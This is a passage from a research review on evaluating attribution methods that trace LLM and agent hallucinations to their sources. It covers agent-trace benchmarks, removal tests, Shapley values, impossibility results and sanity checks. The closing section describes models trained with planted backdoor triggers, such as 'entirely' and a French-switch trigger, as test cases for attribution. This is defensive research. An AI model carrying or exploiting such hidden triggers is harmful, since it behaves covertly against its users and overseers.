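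Distance also makes sources harder to find. On TauBench, a single pass with averaged attention found 59% of sources directly linked to the target and within four turns of it. It found 21% of sources within four turns but two or three links away, and 19% of directly linked sources at least ten turns away. Tang and colleagues argue that the number of links matters far more than distance, but their comparison relies on a group of sources they also call "too small to read". Without that group, the two effects look about equally large on TauBench.

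### Errors with a source and errors without one

The benchmark tags 108 targets as hallucinations, 58 in ConFETTI and 50 in TauBench. Tang and colleagues divide them into three types:

- **Wrong values.** The agent distorts information that is in the conversation. In one case, a tool gave 2:00 AM as the end of an appointment, and the agent wrote "from 1:35 AM to 02:00 PM".
- **Stale context.** The agent follows information that a later turn has replaced. One user asked to cancel a flight and a hotel, then said to cancel only the hotel. The agent cancelled the flight anyway and reported that it had done so.
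- **Inventions.** No earlier turn supports what the agent wrote.

A trace can find the source of wrong values and stale context. For the cancelled flight, the source is the user's first request. The agent may have accurately reported what it did, in which case the mistake was in the action rather than the wording.

An invented detail has no source in the conversation, but with attention scores and the default settings, Tokengeist still returns one because it keeps the highest-scoring turns, however low their scores are. The trace of an invented detail can therefore look as convincing as any other. ContextCite on its own could instead give every sentence a weight near zero, but a missing source wouldn't prove that a statement was false. The reference graphs also show no source for an agent's statements about company policy, such as a refund deadline, because the recorded conversations leave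 the policy out.

For the hallucinated targets, Tang and colleagues measured how well each method found the source of the error and, separately, the evidence that would have corrected it. The results are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1.

| Method | Source of the error | Correcting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention, single pass | 0.155 | 0.296 |
| AT2, single pass | 0.178 | 0.286 |
| AttnTrace, single pass | 0.249 | 0.207 |
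| Averaged attention, Tokengeist | 0.657 | 0.281 |
| AT2, Tokengeist | 0.664 | 0.263 |
| AttnTrace, Tokengeist | 0.636 | 0.280 |

Repeating the attribution made the source of the error much easier to find, but with averaged attention and AT2 it didn't help find the correcting evidence. This makes sense for stale context, because the words "cancelled your flight ticket" go back to the first request and the agent failed to use the user's correction.

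When an agent states a wrong value, the same turn can be both the source of the error and the evidence that corrects it. The agent's "02:00 PM" came from the tool result that gives the end time as 2:00 AM. A trace can lead a reviewer to that result, but it can't explain why the model changed AM to PM.

In a further test, the researchers replaced 19 wrong values from ConFETTI with the right ones and traced the corrected words instead.

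| Method | Direct evidence | All turns in the graph | Original sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention, single pass | 0.903 | 0.375 | 0.132 |
| AT2, single pass | 0.877 | 0.363 | 0.184 |
| AttnTrace, single pass | 0.237 | 0.425 | 0.323 |
| Averaged attention, Tokengeist | 0.903 | 0.792 | 0.484 |
| AT2, Tokengeist | 0.877 | 0.751 | 0.453 |
| AttnTrace, Tokengeist | 0.272 | 0.574 | 0.423 |

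Averaged attention and AT2 were good at finding the direct evidence in one pass because it was only one link away. Repeated passes helped find the rest of the chain. But a reviewer can only run this kind of trace after working out the right value, and by then has probably already found the evidence. With only 19 cases, small differences between methods mean little.

### Who decided what the true sources were

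Language models drew the reference graphs, so mistakes the models share could go unnoticed. Four OpenAI models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.1-Sol, each drew a graph for every target, and software usually chose one that at least two of them agreed on. One author settled 52 difficult cases without knowing which model had drawn which graph.

Three authors also reviewed 100 of GPT-5.4's graphs and found 95% of them correct or nearly so. All three gave the same verdict on 64 of the 100 before discussing their disagreements. The almost perfect agreement that Tang and colleagues report came after that discussion. The review covered an early set of graphs rather than the final ones, which are probably better because most come from newer models given clearer instructions.

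Finding where an agent went wrong is hard for people too. For *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), annotators looked for the earliest step whose correction would have fixed an agent's final answer. They initially agreed 98.9% of the time on whether an answer was hallucinated, but only 77.9% of the time on which step was responsible, even though language models had suggested candidate steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 13 models tested, found the right step 41.1% of the time. That probably understates its ability, because the researchers had removed every case on which Gemini and three other models agreed.

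### Tracing text that another model wrote

None of the four models that traced the TauBench conversations had written them. Tracing with a separate model makes it possible to check commercial agents, as do probes that read another model's text. However, the result shows where information appeared in the transcript, not how GPT-4.1 used it.

Tang and colleagues therefore had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B rewrite the agent's turns and then trace their own text. Tokengeist again did much better than a single pass, raising Llama's link F1 on TauBench from 32.1% to 58.7% with averaged attention. The test covered only targets for which the model had reproduced the whole chain, and these chains were shorter than average. For a sample of Llama's turns, the attention measured afterwards was almost identical to the attention during writing. Having each model trace its own text removes the mismatch between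 the model that wrote the text and the model that reads it, but attention still doesn't show what effect the information had.

In their work on auditing questions, Liu and colleagues had several models trace the actions of Qwen3.5 9B. Two Granite models were better at finding the sources than Qwen3.5 was, although they were much less likely to choose the same actions themselves. The test therefore seems to measure how well a model recognizes where information appears, since Qwen3.5 should have had an advantage if the test measured what had caused its actions. The researchers say that their traces describe the visible history, not causes inside the model.

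Removing text gives more direct evidence of influence. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) trace influence through the earlier sentences of a single answer. Suppose 50% of the influence on a conclusion comes from an earlier sentence of the answer, and 80% of the influence on that sentence comes from one sentence in the prompt. The prompt sentence then accounts for 40% of the influence on the conclusion (0.5 × 0.8), plus any direct influence it has.

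They then blanked out the prompt sentences one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. In every comparison on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the probability fell faster with these scores than with single-pass scores. But the method sets negative influences to zero, so it would miss a correction that had made the false statement less likely without preventing it.

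*Tracing the Cascade* (2026) proposes editing the suspect step and letting the agent continue from there to see whether it now reaches the right answer.

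## Testing whether a blamed input token caused the error

No reference work lists the input tokens that led a model to write "1927", though anyone can check in an encyclopedia whether that year is false. People can guess which words mattered to the model, but its output may have depended on others.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) calls an explanation plausible if people agree with it, and faithful if the model actually relied on the words it points to. It collects human annotations of the evidence for seven tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The annotators agreed with each other fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 to 0.85, but their agreement can't show what a model used. Most people would probably blame "win the Nobel Prize" for the Gleditsch answer. But if the model gives a date in reply to any question that starts with "When did the chemist",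 that explanation is plausible but not faithful.

### Removing the blamed tokens, or keeping only them

To test faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues change the input and run the model again. One test removes the blamed tokens and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls:

comprehensiveness = p(answer | whole input) − p(answer | input without the blamed tokens)

The other test keeps only the blamed tokens:

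sufficiency = p(answer | whole input) − p(answer | blamed tokens alone)

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Suppose the false answer has a probability of 0.30 after the full Gleditsch question, 0.04 without "win the Nobel Prize", and 0.25 after those four words alone. Removing the phrase lowers the probability by 0.26, which is the comprehensiveness, and keeping only the phrase lowers it by 0.05, which is the sufficiency. Both scores are good, but blaming the entire question would score even better, so researchers compare methods that blame the same number of tokens.

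Cohen-Wang and colleagues also test whether attribution scores predict the effects of many random removals. For each removal, they add up the scores of the parts that remain, then check whether the original answer tends to be more probable when the total is higher. Their method, AT2, did better than averaged attention and a gradient method on two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. It roughly matched methods that need dozens of new removals for every answer. But AT2 learns from the effects of removals, so this kind of test favors it.

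Removing a sentence from the prompt can also have little effect on the output even if the model used it. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that removal had a limited effect on biographies, because models can write plausible text from memory. The model may have taken a detail from the prompt originally, then from its weights after the sentence was removed.

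Both tests concern a single prompt, whereas Sun and colleagues check whether the blamed tokens bring the error back in new ones.

### Text unlike anything in training

Removing "win the Nobel Prize" leaves "When did the chemist Ellen Gleditsch?", which is ungrammatical. If "1927" then disappears from the answer, either the missing premise or the broken grammar may be the cause.

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured how often such changes produce unnatural text. They altered 10% to 50% of the tokens in sentences from film reviews and counted a result as unnatural if the model predicted it less well than 99% of the original sentences. They tested two 2024 versions of Gemma 2B, one tuned to follow instructions and the other fine-tuned to classify these reviews. The ranges cover three ways of choosing which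 tokens to alter.

| Change to the blamed tokens | Unnatural to the instruction-tuned model | Unnatural to the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Block attention to them | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Replace them with a "mask" token | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Replace them with an "unknown" token | 97–99.8% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Have another model rewrite them | 1.3–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

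Fine-tuning had made the model less sensitive to damaged sentences, so its low figures don't show that the altered sentences were good English. Blocking attention, the method Cohen-Wang and colleagues use to remove text, made most sentences unnatural for the instruction-tuned Gemma.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains why this matters even if the answer really does change. For example, if a classifier learned the sentiment of single words but never saw a mask token in training, its output for a mask token depends largely on its design and its random initial weights. A removal test compares every word's output with that arbitrary output, so the result depends partly on chance.

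To fix this, they train the model on extra copies of its examples with random tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six classification datasets. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes the same idea in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that an attribution predict the effects of changes to within a stated tolerance and that training has prepared the model for those changes. Neither approach helps a developer who wants to explain an existing model's error, because retraining produces a different model.

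Rewriting the question is more practical, but a natural rewrite can change more than one thing. "Did the chemist Ellen Gleditsch win the Nobel Prize?" keeps all the words that people would blame. However, it no longer presupposes that she won, and it asks for a yes or no instead of a date. If the model stops answering "1927", either change could be the reason. Activation patching and steering avoid broken sentences by changing hidden states, but a changed hidden state can be just as unusual for the model.

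### When either token is enough, and when both are needed

Even if every altered prompt were natural, removing one token at a time could miss the cause of an error. In the question "When did the laureate Ellen Gleditsch win the Nobel Prize?", both "laureate" and "win" falsely imply that she won, so either might be enough to make the model give a false date. Suppose the probability of a false date is 0.9 with one or both of these words and 0.1 with neither. Removing either word alone would leave the probability at 0.9, so neither would appear to matter, although removing both would lower it to 0.1.

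In another case, a false date might be likely only if the question contains both "win" and "Nobel". The probability of a false date is 0.9 with both words and 0.1 otherwise. Removing either word lowers it by 0.8, so deletion gives each word a score of 0.8. The scores add up to 1.6, twice the effect of removing both words.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this double counting. It starts with none of the tokens and adds them one at a time, recording how much each one changes the output when it arrives. A token's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For two tokens, A and B, there are only two orders:

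Shapley value of A = ½ × [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

Here v is the probability of the error when the listed tokens are present. If either token alone is enough to cause the error, A adds 0.8 to v when it is added first and nothing when it is added second. If both tokens are needed, these two values swap. A's average contribution is 0.4 in both cases.

| | Either token is enough | Both tokens are needed |
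|---|---|---|
| Error probability with neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| With A only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| With B only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| With both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Deletion score of each | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The Shapley values add up to the total effect of 0.8, but they don't distinguish the two cases. A developer needs to know which case applies, because removing one word would prevent the error only in the second.

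The four probabilities do distinguish the cases. One summary of them is the interaction:

v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

This is −0.8 when either token is enough and +0.8 when both are needed. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) notes that a complete causal account of n parts takes 2ⁿ runs, which is over a million for a 20-token question, so testing every combination is realistic only for a few suspected words or phrases.

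### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of attribution methods can fail in a similar way. The class includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. These methods have two properties:

- **Complete.** The scores add up to the output for the actual input minus the average output for a baseline, such as a blank input.
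- **Linear.** If the model simply adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

The theorem applies to questions about how a slight change in one input affects the output, such as whether raising the input raises or lowers the output. It assumes that the input can vary over a range and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to behave one way near the actual input and another way farther from it, as neural networks normally are.

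Three models, each with a single input, illustrate the proof. All three output 0 at the baseline input of 0 and 1 at the actual input of 2. Between those points, the first model's output rises steadily, the second's rises to 2 at the midpoint and then falls, and the third's reaches 1 at the midpoint and stays there. Completeness requires the input's score to be 1 in every case. Yet increasing the input slightly from 2 raises the first model's output, lowers the second's and doesn't change the third's.

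Bilodeau and colleagues show that such models exist for any score and any pair of local behaviors. If a user tries to tell from the score whether a model's output is rising or falling, the worst-case chances of recognizing each behavior add up to at most 1. A coin flip also gives a total of 1, with 0.5 for each.

A worst-case result doesn't mean that these methods usually fail in practice, so the researchers also tested them on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method performed close to random guessing on the images.

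None of these models was a language model, and the theorem doesn't directly cover removing a token, because a token has only two values, present or absent. Even so, the Shapley values of 0.4 above don't show whether removing one token would stop the error.

The theorem does not apply to some questions. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change, and these methods work for linear models. Running the model repeatedly also works. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful dependence over 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. If the only changes being tested are keeping or removing each of ten words, 1,024 runs cover every combination.

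Another option is to train a method directly on the question of interest, as Arora and colleagues do. Their method learns to rank a model's parts so that, at any cutoff, the top-ranked parts preserve the model's answer as well as possible. Across four models with up to 8 billion parameters, it scored 5.6 on a public benchmark's leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark essentially tests sufficiency, which is also the method's training objective. The method mainly ranks internal components, so the result doesn't show how well it would find the input token behind a false date.

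*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) later proved that when two inputs carry much the same information, no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rely on different ones. This matters most to someone who wants one ranking to hold across several models, and less to a developer diagnosing one error, who needs an explanation only for the model that made it.

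### Checking that the attribution depends on the model

A much simpler test can rule out some methods. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers and recomputed the attributions. If the attributions hardly change, they can't be explaining anything the model learned.

The researchers used image classifiers, where an attribution is a map of the important pixels. Plain gradients passed, but a popular method called guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map however many layers they randomized. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the scores, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the answer, no longer bore any relation to the original ones. A person looking at the map could easily miss the change in signs.

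The same could happen with text. A heat map that highlights names and dates looks sensible for a false biography, but it would be worthless if a model with random weights produced the same map.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the check's result depends on the task and data, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can respond to the weights, and so pass the check, without being informative.

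### Why this answer and not another

An attribution for "1927" combines the reasons for giving any year with the reasons for giving that one. A contrastive attribution separates them by comparing the chosen token with an alternative:

contrastive score = score for the chosen token − score for the alternative

Suppose "win" adds 1.5 to the model's raw score for "won" and 0.3 to its raw score for "never", while "Ellen" adds 0.4 to both. Subtracting gives contrastive scores of 1.2 for "win" and 0 for "Ellen". This comparison helps explain why the model accepted the premise. Comparing "1927" with "1929" would help explain only why it chose one year over the other, and "win" might then score close to zero because it raises both years' scores about equally.

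The correct answer, if known, is a natural alternative to a hallucinated one. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use the label that the model ranked second as the alternative, which works for classifying reviews. In open-ended text, the model's second choice may be another false name or the same name spelled differently.

A false answer can span several tokens. In the earlier example, a model summarizing an article called an unnamed physicist "Albert Einstein". An attribution for "Einstein" alone would mostly point to "Albert" rather than to the article. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead use the log-probability of the whole passage, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If removing "physicist" from the article lowers the probability of "Albert" from 0.30 to 0.03, this sum falls by 2.3 nats, even if "Einstein" remains almost certain after "Albert".

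But the model can become less likely to produce the exact words and still make the same false claim in other words. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* therefore has the model write new text and uses another model to judge whether that text still implies the original sentence. Even this test would count "Niels Bohr" as a success, although the model has only replaced one invented name with another. Someone trying to prevent invented names in general would need to check whether the new answer contains any unsupported name.

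### Do attributions beat random scores?

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compared eight attribution methods against random scores on two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The data included film reviews, yes-or-no questions and biographies.

An existing test keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, then measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. Methods that assign higher scores on average keep more tokens, which gives them an unfair advantage. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and came second of eight on sufficiency, ahead of integrated gradients, which kept about 18 words and came third.

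Huang and Chan therefore rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of tokens. All eight methods now averaged better than random scores on sufficiency in both models. On the removal test, however, three methods averaged worse than random scores in one model, and two did in the other.

These averages depend heavily on one dataset. In the model with three such failures, scores on the yes-or-no questions ranged from about 1.6 to 2.4, while all other scores were below 0.9. Without those questions, two of the three methods beat random scores, and Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, drops from first place to fourth. Even in the sufficiency test, the methods had an advantage only when the software kept more than about half the tokens. This makes it hard to blame one or two words, though Huang and Chan note that the model may need more context to do the task.

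Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh avoided unnatural text by having another model rewrite the blamed tokens to reverse the prediction. They began with the most-blamed 10% of tokens and added more until the prediction changed or they reached 50%. A better attribution should need fewer changes. For the fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a simple gradient method required changing 32–35% of the tokens in film-review sentences, compared with 44–46% for random choices. For the instruction-tuned version, the best method required changing about 41%, compared with 44–45% for random choices, and no method consistently beat random choices on news articles. The smaller gap is probably more relevant because the instruction-tuned model is closer to the assistants people use.

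Hase and colleagues had similar results with classifiers in 2021. Only their own search method consistently did better than a random search using the same amount of compute.

For long answers, Walker and Ewetz's graphs of influence between sentences gave better attributions than single-pass scores on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, by an average of 11% on two datasets and 16% on mathematics problems. These percentages come from a removal test, which doesn't measure how often the top-ranked sentence caused an error.

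### Planting a known cause

To test an attribution method against a known cause, researchers can train a model to behave in a certain way whenever a chosen trigger word appears, then check whether the method finds that word. In a 20-token question, a random ranking would put the trigger first only 5% of the time.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier with a planted trigger word, "entirely". In an ordinary review, "brilliant" had the highest attribution, which is a sensible reason to call the review positive. When the researchers inserted "entirely", that word had the highest attribution instead. A person marking the evidence would almost certainly have chosen "brilliant" both times.

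*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) uses attribution for a related task, detecting words that a classifier has learned to treat as shortcuts to a label. It compares integrated gradients and LIME with a new method that looks for the attention heads involved in these shortcuts.

Planted triggers could also test the two cases that Shapley values do not distinguish. Researchers could train one model to give a false date if either of two words appears, and another to do so only if both appear. A useful method should tell the two models apart.

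A feature inside the model can get a high attribution score without controlling the behavior that a planted trigger causes. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a trigger makes language models switch to French. Some late-layer features score highly because they help produce the French words, but changing them doesn't control the switch. The paper therefore treats attribution only as supporting evidence and relies on interventions to identify the features that control the switch.

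Planted triggers are usually stronger and more isolated than natural ones, so finding the planted trigger "entirely" is probably easier than finding the words behind an ordinary hallucination. A harder test would use the invented people whose surnames predicted their birth cities. Researchers set the strength of that association, so they could weaken it step by step and see when each attribution method stopped identifying the surname as the cause.
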